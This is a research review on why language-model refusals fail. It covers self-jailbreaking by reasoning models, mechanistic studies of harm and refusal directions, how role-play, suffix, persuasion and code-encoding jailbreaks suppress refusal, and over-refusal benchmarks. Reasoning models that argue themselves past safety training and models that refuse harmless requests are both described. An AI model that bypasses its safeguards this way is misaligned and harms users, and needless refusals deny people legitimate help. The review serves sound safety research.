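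The models do not seem to have copied the excuses from their training data. Yong and Bach found none of the usual phrases in the data for one model, s1.1, which learned to reason from only 1,000 examples. The behaviour also appeared in models trained only by reinforcement learning, which had no example answers to imitate. The models could still recognize harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, their reasoning correctly identified the request as harmful, and when asked to classify harmful requests, they did so correctly 95% to 99% of the time.

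The subject matter cannot be the whole explanation, since training on mathematics lowered the refusal rate of Heimann and Jacob's Qwen model by only 14.5 percentage points. The change in format may matter more. The original models had learned to refuse in direct answers, and their refusal training probably did not cover long passages of reasoning. That would be mismatched generalization, with the unfamiliar text coming from the model instead of the user. Alternatively, the models may have learned to keep working until they found an answer, since every training problem had a solution and giving up was never the right response. This second explanation is closer to the claim that helpfulness has generalized too far.

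Yong and Bach then added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data for a version of s1.1, about one for every 20 other examples. The model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. The safety examples probably taught it to apply what it already knew while reasoning, since so few could hardly have taught it what to refuse across every kind of harm.

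OpenAI's deliberative alignment relies on the same idea, and Yong and Bach's result suggests that such training can be efficient. But the 95% figure is for plain requests, and Yong and Bach also cite studies in which jailbreaks that exploit reasoning still worked on models trained to reason about safety. A model can learn to consider safety as it reasons and still accept a user's carefully built false story.

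### Remedies as tests of the theories

Wei and colleagues could not test their two theories by adding jailbreaks to a model's training data. Consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a request, comes close to such a test.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, collected harmful requests that a model refused in plain form but answered inside a jailbreak. They then trained the model to respond to the jailbreak with its own refusal of the plain request, so people didn't have to write any refusals. The training used between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate of jailbreaks against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. The tests included some jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

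The result favours the theory of mismatched generalization, because it shows that refusals can extend to new forms of request once the training data include some examples. But it does not rule out a conflict, because the prediction that a conflict will persist applies to reinforcement learning, and Irpan and colleagues used supervised training. Supervised training makes the chosen response more likely, so enough of it could overcome a conflict as well as fill a gap in the training data.

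The training also made the model more cautious about harmless requests. Averaged over two sets of attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time, but the model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. A second method instead trained the model's internal activity on a jailbreak to resemble its activity on the plain request. Jailbreaks then succeeded 38.1% of the time, and the model answered 88.3% of the harmless requests. The test included only 191 of these requests, all deliberately difficult, and the researchers left out the harmless training examples that developers usually include to counter this effect.

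Other remedies are meant to keep a model's refusals intact while it learns something else. One is to penalize the model for departing from its starting point, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. If the starting model already refuses harmful requests, the penalty should preserve those refusals.

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared this penalty with five other methods and report that it slowed the growth of vulnerability at large amounts of training. Averaged over all amounts of training, however, jailbreaks on GSM8K succeeded 11.5% of the time with the penalty and 8.5% with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. On the other three datasets, all six methods were within two percentage points of one another. The effect may be weak because the penalty compares the two models on the training requests, so it does little to preserve refusals if these are all mathematics problems that both models answer.

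ORPO had the lowest average on GSM8K, at 6.8%. Its margin of error overlaps with that of supervised fine-tuning, and it also learned from pairs of safe and unsafe responses, so the method alone may not explain the result. Another technique, inoculation prompting, adds instructions that explicitly ask for bad behaviour to some training requests. This is meant to make the model associate such behaviour with those instructions and not adopt it generally. After 800,000 tokens, the model trained with inoculation prompting solved 73.5% of the mathematics problems and let through 9.3% of jailbreaks, while the one trained with ORPO solved 60.0% and let through 8.7%. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that inoculation keeps the model from implicitly learning to answer every prompt, which would be a direct defence against misgeneralized helpfulness. They did not test that explanation separately.

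Heimann and Jacob preserved some refusals by changing which words the training emphasised. In GSM8K, the final answer makes up only about 5% of the text a model learns to produce, and the rest is the working. When they gave the answer and the working equal weight, the Qwen model refused 85.7% of harmful requests instead of 81.0%. Its maths accuracy was 67.4%, nearly the same as before. Ordinary training therefore seems to weaken refusals partly through text that contributes little to learning the task.

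### What it means to generalize further

Whether the experiments support the claim that helpfulness generalizes further than refusal depends on what the claim means. It could mean that helpfulness spreads to more kinds of request, needs fewer examples to spread, or better withstands later training.

To compare spread across kinds of request, a researcher has to allow for how well the model learned each behaviour in training. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) offers a way to do this. The study measured how often models showed a trained persona, or character, inside and outside the domain of their training. The two rates often followed a simple relationship:

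probit(rate outside) = a + b × probit(rate inside)

The probit function converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. A researcher fits the constants a and b for each pair of domains.

Suppose that a is −1 and b is 1. A behaviour that a model shows 84% of the time inside the training domain will then appear 50% of the time outside it, and one that it shows 98% of the time inside will appear about 84% of the time outside. The second behaviour is more common outside the domain only because the model learned it more thoroughly. By a stricter definition, helpfulness generalizes further than refusal only if it is more common outside the training domain when both are equally common inside it.

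None of the experiments described here compared how far help and refusal generalize in the same model. The closest evidence weakly suggests that help generalizes further. Base models learned from mathematics alone to follow instructions on other subjects, whereas Nawal and colleagues found that training on refusals in text reduced harmful tool use but didn't eliminate it. But these experiments used different models and tests, and some of the base models began refusing harmful requests without any examples of refusal.

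The number of examples needed is even harder to compare. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on only ten harmful examples, and 67.5% to 75% of harmful requests then succeeded. Yong and Bach needed only 50 examples to raise a reasoning model's refusal rate above 95%. Neither set is large enough to have taught a model how to help or what counts as harm, so each probably made the model more likely to do something it could already do. To show that compliance or refusal spreads further per example, a researcher would have to train copies of one base model on equal numbers of examples of each, starting from a model with no leaning towards either.

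The ten examples are stronger evidence that later training can easily remove refusals. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri largely prevented this by penalizing changes to the internal states associated with refusing. With this penalty, at most 3% of harmful requests succeeded. Harmfulness scores fell less sharply, from about 3.8 to between 1.85 and 2.5, so some of the remaining responses may not have been entirely safe. The penalty also reduced Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 67%.

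Training for helpfulness can also weaken other values that a model learned earlier. Brazilek and Seawell (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, report that it degraded compassionate values, by an amount that varied by domain.

Helpfulness may be no more resistant than refusal to later training that opposes it. After Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on a small set of example rejections, the model also turned down some reasonable requests. But companies mostly fine-tune assistants on tasks they want done, so in practice later training probably works against refusals much more often than against helpfulness.

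## What happens inside the model

A jailbroken model may have failed to detect that a request was harmful, or it may have detected the harm and complied anyway. Its answer can look the same in both cases. The remedy for the first failure would be to make the model better at detecting disguised harmful requests. In the second, the fault lies in how the model responds to harm it has already detected.

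A model's written reasoning offers some evidence of whether it recognizes a risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently acknowledged the risk before most of the forbidden tool calls that Cartagena and Teixeira examined. But written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, and many models write none. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of recognition in the numbers a model computes as it reads a request.

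### Directions in activation space

A language model splits text into tokens and processes them in a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of thousands of numbers that the next layer takes as input. A token's activation can carry information only about that token and the text before it.

Just as two numbers can give the position of a point on a map, an activation gives the position of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, called activation space. A direction is an arrow in that space. Models seem to represent some features, such as the sentiment of a text, by how far the activation lies along a particular direction.

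The usual way to find a direction is the difference of means. To look for one related to harm, a researcher runs the model on a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones, and records the activation at the same layer and token position each time. The researcher then averages each group and subtracts one average from the other:

d = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

Here m₁ is the average for harmful requests, m₀ is the average for harmless ones, and the bars stand for the length of the arrow, so d has length 1.

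Suppose activations had only two numbers and averaged (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so d is (0.6, 0.8). To see how far a new request with activation (2, 3) lies along d, the researcher multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The sum, called the projection of the activation onto d, is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The harmful average has a projection of 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4, so the new request falls between them, slightly nearer the harmless average.

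A direction that separates the two groups may only track something that tends to accompany harm, such as a blunt tone. To test whether it affects behavior, researchers change the activation h while the model is running and leave the prompt alone. They can add a multiple of the direction, or remove whatever part of the activation lies along it:

- Adding: h′ = h + αd, where α sets the strength.
- Removing: h′ = h − (h · d)d, where h · d is the projection.

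In the example, removal changes (2, 3) to (−0.16, 0.12), whose projection onto d is zero. If a model stops refusing harmful requests when researchers remove a direction, and starts refusing harmless ones when they add it, the direction influences refusal. Careful researchers also test random directions of the same length, because any large disturbance can change what a model writes.

### A direction that controls refusal

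Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied these tests to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made the model refuse harmless ones. They also found that an adversarial suffix, a string of odd-looking text that a search algorithm had optimized to work as a jailbreak, suppressed the same direction.

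In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests too vague to answer and of tasks the model cannot do. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but distinct. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible ones.

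Yet adding any of the 11 refusal directions had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together until the model refused nearly everything. Adding one therefore makes a model more cautious overall without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Arditi and colleagues made no claim about what their refusal direction represents. Removing it might make the model assess a harmful request as harmless, or it might block only the refusal and leave the model's assessment unchanged. These possibilities correspond to the two accounts of a jailbreak, so finding the direction did not show which account is correct.

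### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, told the possibilities apart by comparing activations at two places in the prompt. The first is the last token of the user's message. The second is the last of the special tokens that chat software adds to mark where the message ends and the answer begins. By either position, the model has processed the whole request, but the closing tokens strongly affect refusal. When the researchers left them out, Llama 3 8B refused 59% of harmful requests instead of 96%, and two other models also refused less.

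To find out what each position represents, the researchers averaged the model's activations for harmful requests it refused and, separately, for harmless requests it answered. Harm and refusal go together in these cases, so the researchers separated them by using the model's two kinds of mistakes, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. They checked which average was closer to the activations for each kind of mistake.

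At the end of the user's message, the requests that the model handled wrongly mostly grouped by whether they were harmful. Harmful requests were closer to the harmful average even when the model went on to answer them. At the last closing token, the wrongly handled requests grouped by whether the model refused them. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the models represent harmfulness mainly at the first position and refusal mainly at the second. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) also distinguishes recognizing harm from carrying out a refusal.

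Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of harmless requests when the harmfulness direction was added and up to 100% when the refusal direction was added, so this steering test could not show that the two directions did different things.

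To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Adding a direction that makes a harmless request seem harmful should change the reply from "No" to "Certainly", even though adding the same direction normally produces refusals. The harmfulness direction had this effect, while the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

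The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing than the result for the refusal direction. "No" resembles the start of a refusal, so a direction that only encouraged refusing words would also have kept the reply at "No". Zhao and colleagues think the refusal direction does something close to that.

They then measured the harmfulness signal in prompts that had successfully jailbroken each model. The table shows the percentage that the signal still classified as harmful. In a template jailbreak, the user places the request inside a prewritten setting. In a persuasion jailbreak, the user rewrites the request to argue for answering it. The last column covers plain harmful requests that the model answered without a jailbreak.

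| Model | Optimized suffix | Template | Persuasion | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 100 | 42 | 94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91 | 100 | 65 | 59 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100 | 54 | 75 | 55 |

Suffixes barely weakened the harmfulness signal, and the same was true of templates in the two Llama models, although the models' refusal signals generally fell. Persuasion hid the harm more often, as Zhao and colleagues note, except in Qwen2, where templates hid it more often than persuasion did. The signal also correctly classified most of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it was not simply classifying everything as harmful.

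Llama 3 and Qwen2 apparently failed to recognize the harm in more than 40% of the plain harmful requests they answered (last column), which may explain some ordinary harmful compliance. However, the test set includes subjects such as unqualified professional advice, where people could reasonably disagree about the harm.

Fine-tuning can also stop a model from refusing harmful requests without stopping it from recognizing them as harmful. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on between 50 and 400 examples of answering harmful requests. It began to answer new ones, but its harmfulness signal hardly changed. This fits the earlier finding that helpful-only models often express regret about harmful answers they have just given. The refusal signal also changed little, even though the model had stopped refusing, so after such training the signal evidently no longer shows whether the model will refuse.

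### How role-play weakens refusal

A role-play jailbreak is a good test of the recognition account because the harmful request can still be stated openly. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They put harmful requests from two standard test sets into four role-play settings, each with a persona, a scenario and instructions about the response. Depending on the model and test set, the models refused 41% to 99% of the plain requests but at most about 10% of the same requests in role-play.

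For each harmful request, the researchers wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. They ran both through the model and subtracted the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. Because the two requests in each pair were otherwise similar, most of the difference should have come from harmfulness. They measured this difference with and without role-play, at the tokens of the request and at the tokens that introduce the model's answer.

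They then calculated how much of the original difference survived:

score = (δ · r) / ‖r‖²

Here r is the difference between harmful and harmless requests without role-play, and δ is the same difference with role-play. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong along its original direction as it was without role-play, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. For example, if r is (4, 0) and δ is (3, 1), the score is 12/16, or 0.75. Chowdhury and colleagues call the score harmfulness retention when they measure it at the request, and refusal transfer when they measure it where the answer begins.

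Successful and unsuccessful role-play could be compared in three of the models. In the later layers, when role-play overcame a refusal, harmfulness retention was 0.75 to 0.80 but refusal transfer was only 0.09 to 0.14. When the model refused despite the role-play, refusal transfer was 0.26 to 0.30. In the successful cases, the models therefore still distinguished harmful from harmless requests while reading them, but little of that distinction remained when they began to answer.

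Some of this contrast follows from the method. The request comes before the instructions about the response, so its activations cannot reflect those instructions, while the tokens that introduce the answer come after both. If activations at those later tokens mainly reflect whether the model is about to refuse, the difference between a harmful request and its harmless counterpart is bound to shrink when the model is about to answer both. The scores for cases where the model still refused are informative because this explanation does not apply to them. Even in those cases, role-play had removed about 70% of the original difference.

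The plain requests also came with a short system message that the role-play versions lacked, so role-play was not the only difference. Gemma 2 9B does not accept system messages, yet its scores for successful role-play were 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer, so the pattern does not depend on the missing message, at least in that model.

To test causation, the researchers added the missing difference back at the start of the answer while leaving the role-play in place. At the best settings, the models refused every request that role-play had got them to answer. In the opposite test, the researchers removed the direction on plain requests, which stopped up to 97% of refusals. These tests were exploratory because the researchers computed the directions from the same requests they tested them on.

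They used new requests to test how much each part of the role-play contributed. In one test, they left the scenario in the prompt but shifted the activations toward their average for prompts without it. When the prompt had no persona, this reduced harmful compliance by 13 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. The reduction was largest in Gemma, but the same kind of shift also raised refusals of harmless requests by 87 points in Gemma and about 34 points in Llama. Like the directions that Joad and colleagues added, these shifts restored caution largely regardless of whether a request was harmful.

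In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers traced much of the scenario's effect to three attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from the same request without the scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56 points. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not have this effect. Inserting the three heads' outputs from prompts with the scenario into prompts without it raised harmful compliance by 20.5 points, so these heads account for only part of how the jailbreak works.

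Chowdhury and colleagues call the proposed link between recognizing harm and refusing a "safety relay", and the weakening they observed "safety-relay attenuation". They say they have not identified the mechanism that would carry the signal from the request to the answer. They also did not vary helpfulness training, so role-play might weaken refusals either because training to follow instructions overrides them or because refusal training included few role-play requests.

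### Evidence that jailbreaks hide the harm

Other researchers have found that jailbreaks do reduce recognition of harm. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they calculated the average change it caused in the model's activations, called a jailbreak vector. They then reran successful attempts while subtracting a jailbreak vector, often one from a different type.

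In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the average success rate fell from 100% to less than 5%. Subtracting a random vector left it between 57% and 71%. Even the vector for unreadable suffixes worked against jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Ball and colleagues concluded that different jailbreaks share a mechanism. However, in Qwen 14B, where the intervention worked best, it also reduced accuracy on a test of general knowledge by 16 percentage points.

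The researchers proposed that successful jailbreaks share a mechanism, which is to reduce perceived harm. These jailbreaks lowered the models' activations along a harmfulness direction at the end of the request, although only slightly in MPT 7B. When the researchers removed the part of each jailbreak vector that lay along this direction, the vectors became much less effective as a defense for Vicuna 13B, where 48% of jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 2% before the change. For MPT 7B the success rate rose only from 4.5% to 6.6%, so something else must have made the vectors effective in that model.

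How much a jailbreak lowered perceived harm did not clearly predict how well it worked. Placing a request among unrelated tasks or asking for the answer as a poem tended to lower perceived harm the most, but these were not the most successful types. A persona jailbreak that worked on about 96% of requests to Qwen lowered it much less.

The disagreement with Zhao and colleagues depends partly on what this direction represents. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last closing token represent refusal rather than harmfulness, and they list an earlier version of Ball and colleagues' study among those that measured activations there. If they are right, some of the apparent drop in perceived harm was a drop in refusal. Ball and colleagues checked their direction by showing that adding it made models refuse harmless questions, but adding a refusal direction would have the same effect.

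Because of this problem, they repeated the analysis with activations averaged over the whole request. The conclusions were similar, but the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT 7B. Jailbreaks therefore probably lower perceived harm in these models, though by less than the main analysis suggests.

Subtracting one jailbreak's vector may work against other types simply because it makes the model refuse more. Joad and colleagues produced that effect by adding any of 11 different directions. If so, the jailbreaks all weaken the model's tendency to refuse, but may do so in different ways.

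Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found evidence that different jailbreak methods work in different ways inside the model. They made 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 methods to 300 harmful requests. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from a model's activations at the end of each prompt whether the attempt would succeed. On methods in the training data, the best probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the five models and at least about 70% accurate for the other two.

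The researchers then left one jailbreak method at a time out of the training data and tested the probes on that method. Average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the kind of probe, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes transferred fairly well only in Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt.

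However, some methods worked far more often than others, so a probe could have done well in the first test by learning to identify the method. That would not help it with a new method, even if all jailbreaks had a common mechanism. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks may share features their probes could not find. And because the probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed rather than whether a request was harmful, their failure to transfer does not show whether the models recognized the harm.

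### Which jailbreaks go unrecognized

The two accounts seem to apply to different jailbreaks. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured harmfulness and refusal signals separately for three types of jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B, and found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B. Persona jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. The harmfulness signal disappeared when another model had repeatedly rewritten the request. Requests hidden in code lowered both signals, so they looked much like harmless requests.

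The rewritten requests still produced a refusal signal, but the model answered them anyway. A jailbreak can therefore succeed without a low refusal signal before the answer begins.

Chua and colleagues also measured the harmfulness and refusal signals over the first 32 tokens of the answer. For persona jailbreaks and rewritten requests, the signals were by then as strong as in other harmful answers. For requests hidden in code, they were weaker but still distinguishable from those in harmless answers. A model that misses the harm in a request may thus detect it after starting to comply. But the signals may also merely reflect the harmful words the model has just written.

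The researchers then trained models to make the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together, both in the prompt and in the answer. On average, jailbreaks succeeded less than a quarter as often as before. This fits the idea that the problem was a weak link between recognizing harm and refusing, but the training also included ordinary examples of refusing, which could explain some of the improvement.

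Some jailbreaks supply the opening words of the model's answer. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), this reduced the refusals of a small Qwen model from 100% to 3%, while the harm signal remained strong. The signal was partly bound to persist, because the opening comes after the request and cannot change the activations there. Under a weaker version of the attack, the model refused 41 requests and answered 29, and it was more likely to refuse those with a stronger harm signal. The signal predicted refusal only modestly. In a pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the stronger signal between 63% and 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

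| Jailbreak type | Harm signal at the request | Closer account |
|---|---|---|
| Persona or role-play | Mostly persists | Recognized |
| Optimized suffix | Persists in most tests, lower in Ball and colleagues' | Probably recognized |
| Supplied opening | Persists, partly by construction | Recognized |
| Persuasion | Persists in 42% to 75% of cases | Mixed |
| Repeated rewriting | Disappears, returns during the answer | Unrecognized at first |
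| Request hidden in code | Disappears, partly returns during the answer | Unrecognized at first |

The classification is rough because the studies used different models and measured harm differently. Still, it makes sense that jailbreaks that leave the request readable tend to leave the harm signal in place, while those that rewrite or encode it tend to remove the signal. Self-jailbreaking belongs partly with persuasion, because the justifications the model generates while reasoning lower the perceived harm of the request.

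Requests hidden in code fit Wei and colleagues' theory of mismatched generalization well, because the model can do the task but neither the harmfulness signal nor the refusal signal responds as it should. When the model recognizes the harm but complies anyway, the failure is harder to assign to one of their theories. As Ball and colleagues note, the model's training to follow instructions may have outweighed the refusal, or refusal training may never have connected recognition to refusal in that kind of prompt. Whether the model recognized the harm also affects whether the failure can count as goal misgeneralization, since a model that missed the harm may not have been able to refuse.

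### From a signal to knowledge

Almost all the detailed results come from open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. This work requires access to a model's activations, which companies do not give outsiders for their leading closed models. Chua et al. and Chowdhury et al. also ran some tests on models with about 70 billion parameters, but the leading assistants may work differently.

Most of these studies also look for harm along a single linear direction in activation space, but a model could represent it in a more complicated way. Kirch and colleagues used their probes to steer models toward or away from answering plain harmful requests. Without steering, the models answered 21% of them. Steering with linear probes could lower the rate to 15% or raise it to 28%, while steering with a small neural network could lower it to 5% or raise it to 41%. If a linear harm signal disappears, then,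 the model may still represent the harm in a form the method cannot detect. A finding that a model did not recognize harm is therefore less secure than a finding that it did.

Even when a signal is present, it can be misleading. The probe in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* detected 97% of the harmful requests in one test set but only 49% of the unsafe requests in another, which used different phrasing. After training on more varied examples, the probe detected more of them, but its false alarm rate on harmless requests that sounded dangerous rose from 12% to 64%. It had learned something about harm, but also a good deal about the wording of requests in certain test sets.

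A probe may extract information that the rest of the network never uses, so even a signal that tracks harm perfectly would not establish that the model knows a request is harmful. The best evidence that models can use the signal when asked to judge a request comes from Zhao and colleagues, who asked models directly about harm and found that changing the harmfulness signal changed the reply. It is less certain that models use the signal when deciding whether to help, especially in Qwen2 and Llama 2, where adding the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than adding the refusal direction.

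## Over-refusal as the opposite error

Refusal training can generalize too far as well as too little. Models answer some harmful requests, but they also refuse harmless ones that developers never meant the training to cover. These wrongly refused requests give some idea of what a model learned to refuse.

### Innocent questions with alarming words

*XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for over-refusal with 250 questions that a well-calibrated assistant should answer, in ten groups of 25. All are clearly safe but share vocabulary with unsafe questions. Some use a word with two meanings, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others ask about a historical atrocity, a fictional character's password or killing someone in a video game.

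The researchers also wrote 200 unsafe questions by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) became one about killing a person. The unsafe questions help identify a model that answers everything, since it would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

Two annotators labeled each response and agreed in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. They counted any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even if it was inaccurate, and any mix of refusing and answering as a partial refusal. These are the results on the safe questions.

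| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, guardrail system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Without a system prompt, Mistral answered nearly every safe question but complied with more unsafe ones than any other model. The guardrail prompt made it refuse more of both. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe questions, yet refused fewer safe ones than Mistral did with the guardrail.

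Röttger and colleagues attribute the errors to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to certain words or phrases. Llama 2 evidently interpreted many of the questions correctly but refused them anyway. When asked about killing time at an airport, it first declined to suggest anything harmful, then listed ways to pass the time. With its original system prompt, it fully refused 24 of the 25 questions made safe by a context such as a video game, although it mostly recognized the context. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that models' internal harm signals correctly classified most of the harmless requests that the models refused.

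### One word, two purposes

A small example shows how a model can come to refuse because of a word. Suppose its log-odds of refusing depend on two features of a request:

log-odds of refusing = b + w × (the request contains "kill") + v × (a person would get hurt)

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Let b be −4, so the model refuses an ordinary request about 2% of the time. Its developer trains it to refuse requests to kill a person about 98% of the time, which takes log-odds of 4, so w and v must add up to 8. If the two features always occur together in the training data, the data don't determine how the 8 is divided between w and v.

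| w | v | Kill a person | Kill a Python process | Hurt a person, without the word "kill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 98% refused | 98% refused | 2% refused |
| 4 | 4 | 98% refused | 50% refused | 50% refused |
| 1 | 7 | 98% refused | 5% refused | 95% refused |

All three models do equally well in training. The earlier choice was between refusing harm and refusing whatever resembles past refusals, but here a model can fall anywhere between the two. Giving the word more weight makes a model refuse more harmless requests and answer more harmful ones, so the same fault causes both errors.

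Raising b, by contrast, reduces harmful compliance but increases over-refusal. In the middle row, raising b from −4 to −2 increases refusals of the programming question from 50% to 88%, and refusals of the reworded harmful request by the same amount. A cautious system prompt probably acts much like an increase in b. Adding harmless requests that contain the word "kill" to the training data, with helpful answers, would instead push w toward zero and reduce both errors.

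### A larger and harder test

The XSTest questions soon became too easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of them properly. They built a much larger test automatically. A model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 toxic requests in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five requests meant to look risky but be harmless. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. If they judged a request unsafe, a lightly restricted model answered it, and the request could still be included if they judged the answer safe.

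This produced 80,000 requests. The researchers also assembled a hard set of about 1,000 requests that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, and a control set of 600 toxic requests. They detected refusals by keywords in the full set and had GPT-4 judge the responses to the hard and toxic sets.

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from eight families and ranked them twice, by how many toxic requests each model refused and by how many harmless requests it refused in the hard set. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Claude models refused the most requests of both kinds, while Mistral models accepted most requests. Later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer harmless requests than earlier versions, but also fewer toxic requests.

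These results are now out of date. On the full set, Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the harmless requests and an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 49%. Newer models in the study generally refused fewer than their predecessors.

### How closely the two errors are linked

A larger audit, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), seems to contradict the correlation of 0.89. It measured both errors in 21 models with public parameters, using OR-Bench and three other test sets. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032) and concluded that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about its vulnerability to harmful requests. These are some of their results on OR-Bench.

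| Model | Harmless requests refused | Toxic requests given harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The overall correlation depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without it, the correlation on the published OR-Bench rates is about −0.4. Among the other models, those that refused more harmless requests tended to give fewer harmful answers, though the link is much weaker than Cui and colleagues found.

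The two studies also defined safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of toxic requests, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful answers. A model that corrected the premise of a toxic request therefore did well in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit and badly on OR-Bench's original measure. A refusal rate on toxic requests partly measures how readily a model refuses anything, which helps explain the higher correlation.

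Neither study supports a fixed trade-off. Qwen 2.5 7B made fewer errors of both kinds than Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size, so Llama's many needless refusals were not necessary for its safety. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that models from the same family tended to behave alike across generations and sizes, and they attribute the differences mainly to training after pretraining.

A standard measure from psychology, called d-prime, distinguishes general caution from the ability to tell requests apart:

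separation = probit(share of harmful requests refused) − probit(share of harmless requests refused)

The probit function, used earlier to compare behavior inside and outside a training domain, converts a percentage into standard deviations. If a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, the separation between the two rates is about 1 − (−1), or 2. If it becomes more cautious and refuses 98% and 50%, the separation is still about 2 − 0, or 2, so only its threshold for refusing has moved. At any given separation, refusing more harmful requests means refusing more harmless ones, but training can change the separation too.

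### Wording and context

In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (October 2025) extended XSTest to 340 safe and 240 unsafe questions, adding question types such as role-play. They tested four models and counted full and partial refusals together. DeepSeek R1 refused 3.9% of the safe questions and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%. For Qwen2-VL, which also processes images, the paper reports 27.4% in its detailed results but 57.2% in its text.

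The models showed the familiar trade-off. Qwen2-VL refused more of the unsafe questions than DeepSeek R1 (90.85% against 81.3%), but it also refused more of the safe questions. Among the safe ones, it fully refused almost half of the role-play questions and those about fictional characters' private details, but none that asked for a definition.

Yuan and colleagues also wrote 30 scenarios, such as an ethics course or a magical world, each with 20 questions that were safe in that scenario. DeepSeek R1 complied with more than 60% of the questions on average, while Qwen2-VL refused about 70%. These figures probably exaggerate over-refusal. The researchers described the scenario only at the start, then gave each model the new question and up to four of its own recent responses. By the later questions, the model may have had little or no information about the scenario, and many of those questions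 would be unsafe without it.

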